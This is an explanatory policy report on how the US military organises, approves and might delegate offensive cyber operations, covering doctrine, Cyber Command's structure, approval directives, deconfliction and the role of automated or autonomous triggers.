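# The Spread of Offensive Cyber Capabilities Through Armed Forces and Cyber Effects Triggered Without Human Action

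## What is a military cyber effect, and which units have produced them?

A cyber effect is a change that someone deliberately causes in an adversary's computer system or data, such as slowing a command network to a tenth of its capacity or filling a database of fuel stocks with false entries. An armed force that projects power by producing such changes in or through other people's networks is conducting an offensive cyber operation. For most of the past two decades, a few specialised units conducted these operations, usually under a national command and in close connection with an intelligence agency. That is changing because military planners want ordinary field formations to have cyber effects available, much as they have artillery, and because software can increasingly determine when and where an effect occurs.

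Chatham House's *Offensive cyber operations* (2023) cites a 2022 study that counted 37 states with cyber units or commands, each with its own mandate. The United States has published the most about its own units, so most of the detail below is about them.

The June 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for cyberspace operations, classifies effects by what the target loses. Degrading a system means taking away a stated percentage of its capacity. Disrupting it means stopping it completely for a limited time, and destroying it means stopping it beyond repair, at least for the length of the conflict. Manipulation means altering information so that something fails in the physical world, while the network itself may still appear to run normally.

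### Blinding a radar, stage by stage

A military planner might want to blind an air-defence radar that guides a missile battery, through its network instead of with a bomb, for the forty minutes in which friendly aircraft cross its coverage. Disabling air defences has been a stock example throughout the history of US Cyber Command, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran’s nuclear facilities* (2025). The example shows how much work comes before the effect.

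Operators must first gain access, meaning enough exposure or connection to a system to allow further operations. Military networks are often closed to the internet, so reaching one may require people or equipment physically near the target (an expeditionary cyberspace operation) or a slower, more complicated route.

Next, the operators map the network, look for weaknesses and work out which machine carries the radar's picture to the missile crew. They also need to know what else that machine does, because military, commercial and private users often share networks and a fault can spread from one to another. Then they place a tool, software that will cause the fault on command or under a set condition. The tool may sit there for months. If the adversary discovers it in that time, or a routine update happens to close the way in, the operators have to start again.

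Causing the effect may take seconds, but it uses up what the earlier stages built. The radar crew will eventually notice that something is wrong and look for the cause. The experts who spoke hypothetically to DefenseScoop described access as "burned" once operators have used it. A commander who can get the aircraft through another way may well prefer not to use the tool.

The result of a cyber operation is hard to assess because the damage may not be visible. A satellite can photograph a bomb crater, but a radar with a corrupted data feed may look unchanged. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore warn that the usual count of physical and functional damage does not always capture what a cyber operation did. Someone has to eavesdrop on the other side to find out, and experts cited by DefenseScoop expected that job to fall to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence.

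A similar case occurred in June 2025, when American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) cites anonymous officials who described a cyber operation that helped stop Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at the aircraft. Breaking into a military system inside the fortified sites would have been difficult, so the operators used NSA intelligence to target an "aim point", one mapped node such as a router or a server, on a separate military system connected to the sites.

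It is difficult to judge how much this contributed. The officials would not name the device, and DefenseScoop relayed an Axios report that Washington had also asked Israel to eliminate Iranian air defences. Later cases are also hard to judge. Officials credited Cyber Command with cutting power to Venezuela's capital and disrupting air-defence radar during the capture of President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. In March 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors at the start of a new campaign, as quoted in Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). Because these accounts come from the attacker and give no figures, they are weak evidence of how well cyber effects work, though they are good evidence that such effects now accompany large American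 operations. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy researcher who welcomed the Iranian and Venezuelan operations, told The Record that she would not generalise from them to a conflict with China.

Operations of this kind begin with a long intrusion. Daniel Moore calls them presence-based and distinguishes them from event-based operations, in which forces in the field directly activate a tactical tool. The framework in *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) builds on his distinction. The difference matters for equipping ordinary units, since a brigade on the move can carry a tool but can hardly spend a year inside an enemy network.

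### Espionage, defence and offence

Before the radar fails, the operators do mostly what a spy would do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify gaining access, mapping and placing tools as "exploitation", and use "attack" only for actions that take some function away from the user. Espionage can end with exploitation, but an offensive operation also needs it as preparation.

Most cyber defence happens inside one's own network, where defenders block malicious software or isolate a compromised machine. But US doctrine also allows defensive "response actions" in somebody else's network without the owner's permission, and some of these may damage enemy systems badly enough to count as a use of force. From the outside, such an action can look identical to an offensive one. The Joint Chiefs distinguish the two by the intent of the authority that gives the order, regardless of the technique, tool or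 unit used. A mission is defensive if its purpose is to defeat an ongoing or imminent cyber threat, and otherwise it is offensive.

This works for the side that knows its own intent, but a state that finds a foreign intruder in its radar network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or has reached the third stage of an attack. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge the same problem in judging their own adversaries, and tell planners to use the neutral phrase "malicious cyberspace activity" for what they find.

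Spying and attacking also interfere with each other. A 2009 National Academies chapter, *A Military Perspective on Cyberattack*, describes the ongoing disagreement over whether to shut down an enemy's communication channel or keep listening to it. It adds that one American unit could plant false information in an enemy database and another could steal that information and believe it.

### Why specialists did this work first

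The people who could get into foreign networks already worked in signals intelligence. When the Pentagon set up a command for offensive network warfare under US Strategic Command in January 2005, it put the director of the NSA in charge. American law separates intelligence operations, under Title 50 of the US Code, from military operations, under Title 10, and the NSA in its intelligence role was not supposed to damage the systems it entered. With one officer holding both posts, the same headquarters could plan an attack using the intelligence it had gathered. The National Academies noted that this arrangement made it easier to coordinate intelligence and military operations.

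Scarcity, the need for secrecy and the risk of spillover all favoured a small number of teams that knew about each other and worked at a distance from the commanders they supported. Using a tool may reveal how it works, and an adversary who finds it can copy it at almost no cost. Several agencies may be inside the same foreign network at once, so that a careless move by one exposes the rest. Effects can also spread to countries that have no part in the fight.

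The idea that cyber weapons should be treated like any others dates back to at least 2009, but the US military took much longer to put it into practice. That year, the National Academies described a view in US military thinking that planners should choose between a cyberattack and a laser-guided bomb on suitability alone, with neither requiring extraordinary authority. In 2026, Lieutenant General William Hartman, the acting head of Cyber Command, told senators that the military had "graduated" to treating the two alike, The Record reported.

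### Cyber Command and the forces around it

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command on 23 June 2009. It absorbed the offensive network command and a separate task force for defence, and began operating in 2010, still under Strategic Command. Congress authorised its promotion to a full combatant command in 2016, and President Trump directed it in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the command. The promotion took effect in May 2018, according to the service's *Defense Primer* on cyberspace operations. Cyber Command's headquarters is at Fort Meade in Maryland, beside the NSA, and one officer still leads both.

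The command's operating arm is the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon began to build in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) reports that the force had 133 teams and around 6,200 people by 2018, and was authorised in 2022 to add up to 14 more teams. Combat mission teams conduct mostly offensive operations for other commanders. National mission teams work against foreign actors who threaten the United States. Protection teams defend military networks, and support teams supply analysis and planning. The original 133 included 68 protection teams and only 27 combat mission teams, so the teams that would blind a radar for a regional commander were always a small part of the force.

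Cyber Command gets these people from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps rather than recruiting them itself. Each service trains and supplies teams through a component: Army Cyber Command, Fleet Cyber Command, Air Forces Cyber and Marine Corps Forces Cyberspace Command. The head of each component also runs a joint headquarters that directs teams on Cyber Command's behalf.

The services also retain cyber units of their own, which are much larger on paper than the forces aligned with Cyber Command. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit for Congress, counted 81 organisations with 14,542 military and civilian personnel aligned with Cyber Command at the end of 2024, and 330 service-retained organisations with 45,442. About 20,000 of the service-retained personnel belong to Air Force communications squadrons, which keep networks running rather than carry out attacks. A commentator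 in War on the Rocks places the authority for offensive operations "almost exclusively" with Cyber Command and its national mission force. The rules for approving an effect, which a later section covers, also make headcount a poor measure of offensive capability.

In June 2026, a commission convened by two Washington think tanks proposed creating a separate Cyber Force of about 20,000 active-duty personnel rather than spreading the capability outward. Days later, Novelly (2026) reported in *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* the defeat of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's amendment to create one under the Army. Critics worry, among other things, that infantry divisions and fleets would wait longer for cyber support if the operators belonged to another service. Rudd (2026), the current head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua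 M. Rudd* that his teams met readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

### Battalions, brigades, corps and combatant commands

Arguments about spreading cyber capabilities are largely about how far down the military hierarchy those capabilities should go. The unit sizes below are rough figures for the US Army, and real units vary a good deal.

| Level | Rough size | Usual commander | Role |
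|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 300 to 1,000 | Lieutenant colonel | Fights a local action |
| Brigade | 3,000 to 5,000 | Colonel | Combines several battalions |
| Division | 10,000 to 20,000 | Major general | Combines several brigades |
| Corps | 20,000 to 45,000 or more | Lieutenant general | Directs several divisions in a campaign |
| Combatant command | No fixed size | Four-star general or admiral | Directs forces from all services in a region or for a function |

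Cyber Command is one of eleven combatant commands, as is Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Many of the Army's Cyber Mission Force teams belong to "cyber battalions" for administrative purposes but take their operational orders through Cyber Command, so an infantry commander may not be able to call on the cyber operators in a battalion.

### Automated, autonomous, and where the human stands

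Automated software follows a rule that a person fixed in advance. An automated trigger starts the effect when a set condition is met, with no further human act. The radar tool has such a trigger if it cuts the data feed at two in the morning, or when the radar begins to track an aircraft. Autonomous software carries out a task through cyberspace without real-time human control, and may choose which node to disable or how to reach it. This category includes AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal. The boundary is blurred in practice, because software that follows a long enough list of rules can look as if it is making choices.

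Automation is common in cyber defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff observed in 2018 that automated procedures are often more likely than manual ones to succeed initially against an intruder, because events move quickly and many machines are involved. However, blocking traffic in one's own network is a much smaller step than damaging someone else's network.

Such software can run with three levels of human involvement. In the first, often called "in the loop", the software proposes or prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. A supervisor "on the loop" lets the software act but watches and can stop it, which works only if the supervisor has time to notice a problem and a working connection to the tool. "Out of the loop" means that no one takes part once the system has started. Someone still built the software and decided to release it, perhaps months earlier and with outdated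 information about the target.

The human role can change from one stage to the next. An officer might approve the entry into the radar network, let supervised software map it, and then personally order the effect. Calling a whole operation "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless we know which stage the word refers to.

Spreading cyber capabilities and automating them are separate changes. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) expect armed forces in a large war to move strategic assets from "high-level, specialized organizations" to tactical units. That could happen with a person still activating every tool by hand. Cyber Command could also plant a tool with an automated trigger without delegating anything. If both changes happened together, a lieutenant colonel with a few hundred soldiers might release software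 that triggers automatically in a network no one in the battalion has mapped.

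## Why spread cyber capabilities to ordinary units, and why keep them central?

Bobenrieth and Watts, specialists in military law, explain in three steps why cyber effects might move down to ordinary units. Armed forces are merging cyber operations with their other weapons, headquarters will have to scatter to survive a large war, and scattered headquarters that lose contact with one another will need authority of their own. The US Army has published doctrine for the first two steps, but the third is mostly a forecast about a kind of war the United States has not recently fought.

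### From integration to delegation

The Army calls this merger "multi-domain operations". In its 2022 operations manual, the term means combining the capabilities of the Army and the other services on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Planners put cyber effects and artillery barrages in the same plan and treat both as "fires", the former non-kinetic and the latter kinetic. In its 2023 publication *Information*, the Army goes further and instructs its forces to take the initiative in attacking enemy data and networks.

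None of this requires a brigade to own a cyber weapon, because a division could write a cyber effect into its plan and have a team at Fort Meade deliver it.

Dispersion is a response to sensors and long-range missiles. The large command posts of recent counter-insurgency campaigns gave off strong electronic signals that could let a well-equipped enemy locate and strike them. The Army's 2022 manual for commanders and staffs therefore favours smaller posts that move often. Each would have fewer specialists. Bobenrieth and Watts describe a 2017 exercise in which a lawyer less than a year out of law school spent three weeks as the only attorney advising a corps operations centre, and they think such assignments may become normal.

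If jamming and missile strikes cut a brigade off from its superiors, a rule that only a distant official may approve a cyber effect amounts to a ban. Bobenrieth and Watts therefore predict that a large war "seems likely to demand delegation to lower levels of command". But they acknowledge that even the 2023 publication does not clearly provide for brigades or smaller units approving cyber operations on their own. They see a possible sign of change in joint targeting guidance, under which commanders should seek permission for such effects and allow time for it. This is weak support, because commanders who must ask for permission have not been given the authority to approve these effects themselves.

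Ruder (2015), in *Strategic Uncertainty*, traced the forecast to a 2012 joint concept, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected control of some cyber capabilities to pass to lower echelons, at a level still "to be determined". Ruder, an Army colonel, distinguished doctrine, which guides today's forces in using what they have, from concepts, whose writers propose future solutions and need not limit themselves to current law, policy or technology. In 2023, the Army's information doctrine still did not clearly give brigades this authority.

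The argument for delegating authority in case communications break also has a gap. A brigade that has lost contact with higher headquarters has probably also lost its route into distant networks and up-to-date intelligence on what is in them. It could then use its authority for little except the short-range tools it carries, the event-based kind described in *Cyber Effects in Warfare*. Broken links are a good reason to delegate those tools, but not operations that depend on a long intrusion.

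### What a nearby unit can do

A military network that is not connected to the internet may still use a radio link that a ship, a drone or a patrol can receive. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Cyber Warfare Capable Carrier Strike Group* (2018) argues that carrier groups should have their own cyber weapons and operators because not every use of such a weapon is strategically significant. It relies on a fictional attack on ports in the Pacific, so it is evidence of what some naval officers wanted, not of what a ship can do.

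In *The Things that Bedevil U.S. Cyber Power*, Edwards (2025) draws on his experience as a Marine cyberspace officer in the Indo-Pacific, where he served with operators who knew the region and worked closely with allied forces. He writes that several times they had found an intruder and were ready to strike back, but were told to hold while Cyber Command's more experienced operators assessed the situation. By the time the reports had passed through several headquarters, the intruder had often gone.

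Edwards gives no dates or targets, so it is hard to tell whether a quicker response would have achieved much. Striking back at an intruder may also mean acting in a third party's network, which is not necessary when striking an enemy radar. Still, he weakens the objection that field units lack skill, because many of these Marines had already worked on national missions at Fort Meade. But they had gained much of their experience in the central organisation, and a force that spread its people out would still need somewhere to develop them.

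The most common complaint is that cyber support is too slow. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, Neslony (2026), an Air Force officer with more than twenty years in the field, recalls special operations forces needing cyber operators to locate a kidnapped aid worker within thirty minutes. Neslony says that commanders stopped asking for cyber support in emergencies because they had learned not to expect it in time. An article from the Hoover Institution similarly reports that commanders of Marine task forces often assume offensive cyber support is unavailable because requesting it is so laborious. However, finding a hostage is intelligence work and need not damage anything, so the kidnapping is better evidence that cyber support is slowly organised than that local commanders need to be able to cause effects themselves.

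Carvelli (2018), in *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities*, compares two ways of achieving the same result. A commander can approve the bombing of a building in minutes, but approval to disable a router with a virus takes hours or days, so the commander will tend to choose the bomb. The scenario is hypothetical and reflects the approval chain when Cyber Command was still under Strategic Command. Still, it identifies a real drawback of central control, since the slower option may be the less destructive one.

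Edwards also argues that China, Russia and Iran already assume that cyber effects belong at the tactical level. Russia's record in Ukraine gives this claim little support. In *The Missing Grammar of Cyber Operations*, Cardon and Harry (2026) conclude that Russia's cyber operations around the 2022 invasion did not reliably align with its ground manoeuvre, firepower or logistics. In *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare*, Bass and Shives favour delegation but note that Russia's best operators work in departments that specialise in intelligence and subversion. On this evidence, Russia looks more like another centralised cyber power than a model for spreading the capability to ordinary units.

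### What central control protects

Neslony estimates that only "dozens" of people in the whole Cyber Mission Force can build a tool or alter it during an operation. The rest depend on tools that this small group and NSA engineers made in advance, and the operation stalls when a tool does not fit the target. Bass and Shives concede that each tool has to be tailored to its target and that access to strategic targets is expensive to gain and keep. If the services divided a few dozen people among all their brigades, ships and air wings, most units would have nobody who could adapt a tool, so faster approval would not help them much.

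Tools can also stop working after they are used, because defenders who notice an effect may reset passwords and patch the weakness that the tool exploited. Cardon and Harry therefore describe a cyber effect as an expenditure of access. Under delegation, the unit that uses up the access may not be the one that needed it most. A battalion might use a tool to win an afternoon's fight, and a theatre commander who had been saving the same weakness for the first night of a campaign would lose it. The battalion commander might never learn of this, since the theatre commander's plan would be secret.

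Saving a tool is also risky. Cardon and Harry point out that systems harden and opportunities close, and a headquarters that always waits for a better moment may end up with nothing usable. They call for judgement about when to use access. This is a reason to have someone who can compare the competing uses, but not to refuse every local request.

A similar conflict arises over whether to disrupt an enemy system or keep listening to it. Military planners call weighing these options intelligence gain/loss. Suppose a brigade shuts down the computers of a supply depot while the NSA is reading the depot's messages to track fuel along the whole front. The technicians who repair the computers may also find the eavesdropping, or the depot may switch to couriers. The rest of the army would then lose its view of the enemy's fuel in exchange for a few hours of confusion at one depot. The brigade's staff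 cannot weigh that loss if nobody has told them about the source.

Edwards accepts that cyber effects risk escalation, exposed intelligence sources and collateral damage, but argues that other weapons carry such risks too, and that commanders manage them with rules of engagement and legal advisers. He wants a cyber equivalent of fire support coordination measures, the agreed lines and zones that mark where artillery units may fire freely and where they must ask first.

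He is right that a shell can also destroy an intelligence source. But an artillery zone works because everyone can find it on the same map. Cardon and Harry argue that cyberspace has no such ready-made terrain, because a server matters only for what some organisation uses it for, and staff must study that organisation to find out. A headquarters could still issue a list of systems that local units must leave alone, but if the list were precise enough to be useful, its readers might be able to work out where the intelligence was coming from.

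The dependence on intelligence also affects how a state should organise its cyber forces. Putting intelligence and military operators in one organisation can make the handover from reconnaissance to attack more efficient, spread knowledge between them and reduce duplicated work. But the organisation may drift from collecting information towards causing damage, and a foreign state that discovers one of its intrusions has more reason to fear an attack. The combined arsenal may become less cost-effective in the long run. Moving operators to brigades would lose some of the benefits without clearly removing the drawbacks, because a brigade would still need the intelligence agency's reconnaissance for anything beyond its immediate surroundings.

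Cyber effects can cross borders through civilian networks. Carvelli cites Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and then turned up on computers around the world. Bass and Shives cite NotPetya, which began as an attack on Ukraine in 2017 and caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Neither case involved a local commander, though people often use both to argue for central control. Stuxnet was reportedly a joint project of some of the best American and Israeli teams, and Western governments blamed NotPetya on Russian military intelligence. The two cases are better evidence against anyone releasing software that copies itself than they are for central control.

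Central control is easier to justify when other governments have to agree to an operation. An operation against an enemy may have to run through an ally's network, and Smeets, in *NATO Allies Offensive Cyber Policy*, proposes a memorandum among NATO members on what to weigh before one of them causes effects in another's systems. A battalion commander could not settle such a question. A July 2019 article in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, described the American approval process as deliberately inflexible, to avoid an international incident if an operation hits more than its target. The article predicted that the restrictions would loosen in a full-scale war against a specific enemy, which is close to what Bobenrieth and Watts predict.

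Giving commanders new authority over cyber operations only after fighting started would expose a shortage of skill among them as well as among operators, since they would have had little chance to practise using it. The *Proceedings* article warned that most Navy and Marine Corps commanders would reach their posts over the following decade with too little exposure to cyber warfare, and called for formal training and realistic exercises. In *War on the Rocks*, a critic of planning at operational headquarters wrote that most of the cyber plans there bore little relation to what friendly forces could do or where the enemy was vulnerable.

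Neslony hopes that AI agents will reduce the skill needed for cyber operations by taking over reconnaissance, checks on access and the choice of tools. This could ease the shortage of operators. But it would do little to help an infantry commander judge whether an effect is worth the access it uses up, and it would let more units get that judgment wrong.

### Which effects suit local control

People, tools and authority need not move down the hierarchy together. Ruder recommended attaching cyber teams to tactical units for particular missions, not permanently, so that commanders can send scarce experts where they are most useful. Neslony would copy the joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who accompanies ground troops and may call in air strikes within limits set in advance by higher commanders, but who does not command the aircraft. Permission given in advance would still apply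 if the radio link failed, so this approach answers much of the communications argument without giving a brigade unlimited authority.

Setting the limits is harder. Carvelli would confine operational commanders to a menu of reversible effects approved by national leaders. These include flooding a website with traffic, encrypting files with a key that the attacker keeps, scrambling data in a recoverable way and faking damage. But one of his examples, encrypting files at North Korea's two oil refineries, would cut fuel for farming as well as for military vehicles. Decrypting the files later would not bring back a lost harvest, so requiring effects to be reversible is not enough by itself.

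Cardon and Harry would consider who bears the consequences and keep some decisions at a higher level, particularly where an effect might have strategic results, reveal a sensitive capability, affect civilian systems or change the risk of escalation. Carvelli reports that Cardon, the former head of Army Cyber Command, had complained that cyber was sometimes harder to use than a physical weapon, so he is hardly a natural opponent of delegation.

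The examples below show how these considerations might apply. Two of them, the targeting system and the traffic signals, come from a think-tank study of what tactical commanders might want, which Ruder cites.

| Effect | Suited to local control? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the targeting system of a nearby enemy weapon | Usually | Military equipment, short range and little time to ask |
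| Cutting an enemy unit's local data link for an hour | Often | Someone must first check whether friendly intelligence is using the link |
| Switching off traffic signals in part of a city | Rarely | Brief and local, but ambulances and civilians use the same roads |
| Encrypting a refinery's computers | No | National economic effects, even if the files are recoverable |
| Blinding a radar through access that took months to build | No | Other commanders may need the access more |

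The need for speed limits what local units can safely attempt. The cyber-conflict scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. A rushed operation is more likely to hit the wrong system, and a powerful one needs longer preparation to stay under control. Bass and Shives accept this as a constraint on cyber tools. If Maschmeyer is right, a unit that has to act within minutes can keep control only if it aims for a modest effect, such as briefly interrupting one piece of military equipment. Neslony thinks the trade-off results from how Cyber Command built its force and that better tools and training could remove it. But by his own account, only the few dozen elite operators consistently combine speed, intensity and control today, and a typical brigade would be least likely to get those operators.

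## Who must approve a cyber effect, and how does a field commander request one?

In the United States, the president holds the power to approve offensive cyber operations and can delegate parts of it. C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military electronics, reported in October 2020 that the defence secretary and Cyber Command had received some of this power. Officials thought operational and tactical commanders could receive it too in the near to middle term. Most of the rules are classified, so outsiders must piece them together from a leak, a few official remarks and press reports.

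### From PPD-20 to NSPM-13

Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which President Obama signed in October 2012, required the president's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. The directive was classified, but its wording is better known than that of anything that replaced it because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it and the Guardian published it in June 2013.

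Several agencies also reviewed proposals for offensive operations. Jensen and Work (2018), in *Cyber Civil-Military Relations*, describe what each tended to want. Soldiers wanted to act, and intelligence officers wanted to keep watching the target. Diplomats worried about third countries and often preferred a criminal investigation or a technical clean-up. Working-level officials had no clear "referee" to settle their disagreements, so proposals stalled. Some agencies responded by pursuing their goals through other procedures with separate legal authorities. This weakens the case for PPD-20 as a safeguard, because agencies could avoid its review.

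In its 2018 defence act, Congress confirmed that secret military operations in cyberspace can count as "traditional military activity". American law otherwise treats many secret actions abroad as covert action, which requires a formal written finding by the president. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, traces the department's current posture to this change.

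President Trump also replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is still classified. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in a 2020 speech that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Press reports in 2018 said the military could skip the lengthy review if an effect did not amount to a use of force, or would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm.

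Jensen and Work quote a Politico report that the change put cyberattacks "on the same level as kinetic operations", which supposedly need neither high-level approval nor discussion between agencies. This probably overstates the change, because Ney described a delegation with limits. The comparison with physical weapons is also misleading, because a captain can call in an air strike quickly only after a president has decided to fight in that country.

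The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022. In November of that year, the press reported that the Pentagon would keep most of its delegated powers, but the government has not published the revised text either.

### What the 2026 documents add

The White House published a four-page national cyber strategy in March 2026. *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as more a statement of goals than a strategy and says the implementation plan was still under embargo. If the administration has changed who may approve a cyber effect, the change is more likely to appear in that plan or a classified order than in the strategy itself.

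Sutton's office has been writing a more detailed strategy for the Pentagon. On 2 September 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* cited three anonymous sources, two of whom warned that the strategy could come later. Sutton spoke about her priorities at a conference on 22 September, but Otto's account does not mention a published strategy. There was still no public sign of one in early December, though the Pentagon may have issued it quietly or in classified form. The latest strategy with a known public version is therefore the one in the Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023). In it, the department promises to be attentive to how adversaries perceive American cyber campaigns and to the risk of unintended escalation.

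Officials have previewed the new strategy's aims but not its approval rules, so it is unclear whether commanders who receive more cyber options may use them without asking for approval. Sutton (2026) told a House committee in April that the strategy would give the president and the defence secretary a full range of options, and that the Pentagon would also offer combatant commanders "a wider range of options". Defense One expected the strategy to move cyber tools further into routine planning, alongside air strikes, and found a contractor's job advertisement that mentioned about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort.

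Sutton's office could not settle that question alone. By law it supervises cyber policy and controls Cyber Command's administration, readiness and specialised equipment. It does not control operational matters, which go through the combatant commands.

A separate White House memo of August 2026 lets vetted American companies run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*). The companies need government approval and may not target state-directed hackers. The memo gives a brigade no new authority, but it adds to the number of operators who might already be inside a foreign network.

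### A brigade asks for help with a radar

In *Cyber Support to Corps and Below*, Klipstein and Senft (2016) imagine an Army brigade under artillery fire. A small drone has found the target acquisition radar of a Russian-made Buk-M3 air-defence system, hidden in a makeshift refugee camp. An assault or a bombardment would kill many civilians, so the brigade's cyber and electromagnetic staff suggest disabling the radar with a cyber operation. The brigade practised something similar before it deployed, but the staff doubt that all the agencies involved can coordinate in time.

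Klipstein and Senft, two Army majors, end their story there. Under the usual Army and joint procedures, the request would then proceed roughly as follows.

The brigade's staff fill in a standard form, the cyber effects request format, describing the target, the effect they want, when it must begin and how it fits the commander's plan. The drone has shown them where the radar is, but not what software it runs or how it sends data to the missile launchers. Without these details, the form is likely to come back with questions. Inexperience makes this worse. For the 2017 fiscal year, the Army authorised no posts for cyber officers in its brigades, divisions and corps, so electronic warfare officers did the planning.

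Staff at division and corps then check whether one of their own units could do the job and how urgent the request is compared with others. They have to reject or delay some requests. Sutton said in September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have", though she did not say how many requests fail.

If nobody in the corps can help, the request goes through the regional combatant command to Cyber Command, whose operators look for a way into the radar. This step can take far longer than the others, partly because operators normally test their software thoroughly to limit collateral damage. The brigade found the radar only moments ago, so it depends on someone having already prepared access to the radar's network.

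Lawyers and intelligence officers can do some of their work in the meantime. The lawyers check that the radar is a lawful target, that existing authority covers this effect in this place, and that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The commander is asking for a cyber effect because it might spare the people in the camp, but the lawyers would still want to know whether the radar shares a generator or a data link with, say, a field clinic.

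Intelligence officers weigh the intelligence gain/loss and ask whether the effect would use up access that another commander needs. Klipstein and Senft warn that defenders can turn the traces of one operation into a digital signature and search for it worldwide, so that commander may be on another continent.

The request finally reaches an official who can approve it, refuse it or ask for something more limited. In the arrangement C4ISRNET described, that official would be at Cyber Command or in the defence secretary's office, unless the effect went beyond what the president had delegated. By this time the vehicle-mounted radar may have moved. A quick refusal can be more useful to the brigade than a late approval, because the commander can turn to another plan.

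Klipstein and Senft give no times for any of these steps, so we cannot use their scenario to estimate how long a real request takes. But they make clear that some of the delay has a purpose. They think the possible loss of a tool or an access route deserves a cost-benefit analysis at the strategic level, and fast, decentralised operations leave no time for one.

### Checking with other operators

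Before approving an effect, officials must also check whether it would interfere with another friendly operation, a process called deconfliction. Cyber operators have no shared map of boundaries to keep them apart, and Klipstein and Senft point out that secrecy often prevents one team from knowing what another is doing.

Klipstein and Senft warn about hurried planning with an example from 2008, when a US military task force attacked a website that it blamed for inciting violence in Iraq and destroyed data on servers in three countries. The CIA and Saudi intelligence had been running the site together as a trap to watch extremists. Klipstein and Senft call this "digital fratricide". But the Washington Post reported in 2010 that the military had gone ahead over the CIA's objections, after officials from several agencies had argued about it. On that account, the agencies consulted each other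 but lacked an agreed way to decide whose interest came first, a problem that a faster messaging system between brigades and the CIA would not have solved.

C4ISRNET reported that deconfliction for tactical operations would probably mean notifying others that an operation was about to take place in a particular area. This is quicker than asking for their consent, but anyone who might object has to read the notice, recognise the danger and respond before the effect begins. An intelligence agency may also hesitate to object if doing so would reveal that it has a source in the network.

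The August memo on private companies makes this harder. Defense One noted that it raises questions about how the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense will avoid disrupting one another's operations. A company chasing a ransomware gang could end up on the same rented server as a military team.

### Having a tool, having authority and having standing permission

Giving a brigade cyber capabilities can mean any of three things. The brigade may have a tool, meaning the software and equipment, and people who can operate it. Its commander may have authority to approve the tool's use. Or a higher commander may have given standing permission, usually through rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom units may use force. The brigade can then act without a new request whenever the stated conditions apply.

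A commander may have some of what a cyber effect requires, such as equipment or authority, but lack the rest. In 2020, the Army was developing a vehicle-mounted system for its brigades that could intercept signals, jam them and deliver cyber effects by radio. But C4ISRNET reported that ordinary brigade soldiers would not have the extra training for cyber work, so a specialist team would have to come and plug in its own equipment. A combatant commander might have authority to approve an effect but no team with access to the target.

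Authority can also depend on how the effect reaches its target. C4ISRNET reported that tactical commanders had "much more leeway" with jamming and with cyber effects delivered by radio, and that units had used this to "skirt" the restrictions on other cyber operations. In exercises in the California desert, Army teams attacked Wi-Fi equipment over the air and gained access to security cameras. The brigade facing the Buk might therefore be allowed to jam the radar on its commander's own authority, but need approval from Washington to disable it for the same length of time through a distant network.

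It makes sense to treat jamming more leniently because it works only within range and stops when the transmitter is switched off. This reasoning is much weaker for software sent by radio, which might stay in the target or spread from it as if it had arrived through the internet. A rule based on the delivery route is easy to apply in the field but does not match the risk very closely.

The rules of engagement for cyber operations are mostly classified. In 2018, as the government was replacing PPD-20, Jensen and Work quoted Keith Alexander, a retired general and Cyber Command's first head, as complaining that the United States lacked "clear rules of engagement" for offensive operations. Too little is public to judge whether his complaint still holds.

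### Approval before the target appears

A higher commander can shorten the chain by approving a category of effects in advance. For example, the permission might cover interrupting air-defence radars of a particular model, inside the division's area, for up to an hour at a time. Lawyers and intelligence officers would review the category once, and other agencies could list the systems they want left alone. When a radar appeared, the brigade would only have to confirm that it met the conditions and notify the other operators. That could remove several headquarters from the chain, but someone would still need to have prepared access to that model of radar.

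Jensen and Work propose something similar at the national level. They imagine that Cyber Command detects intruders in American critical infrastructure during a large Russian military exercise. Analysts blame Russia but cannot tell whether the intruders are spying or preparing an attack. If the military were free to respond to the worst case, it might attack Russian command systems, lose several espionage operations and frighten Moscow into escalating. Under the proposal, the agencies would have settled their differences beforehand, and civilian officials would then have approved a set of responses in advance. Cyber Command could quickly use older tools whose loss would not harm current espionage, while diplomats protested and the Treasury warned of sanctions.

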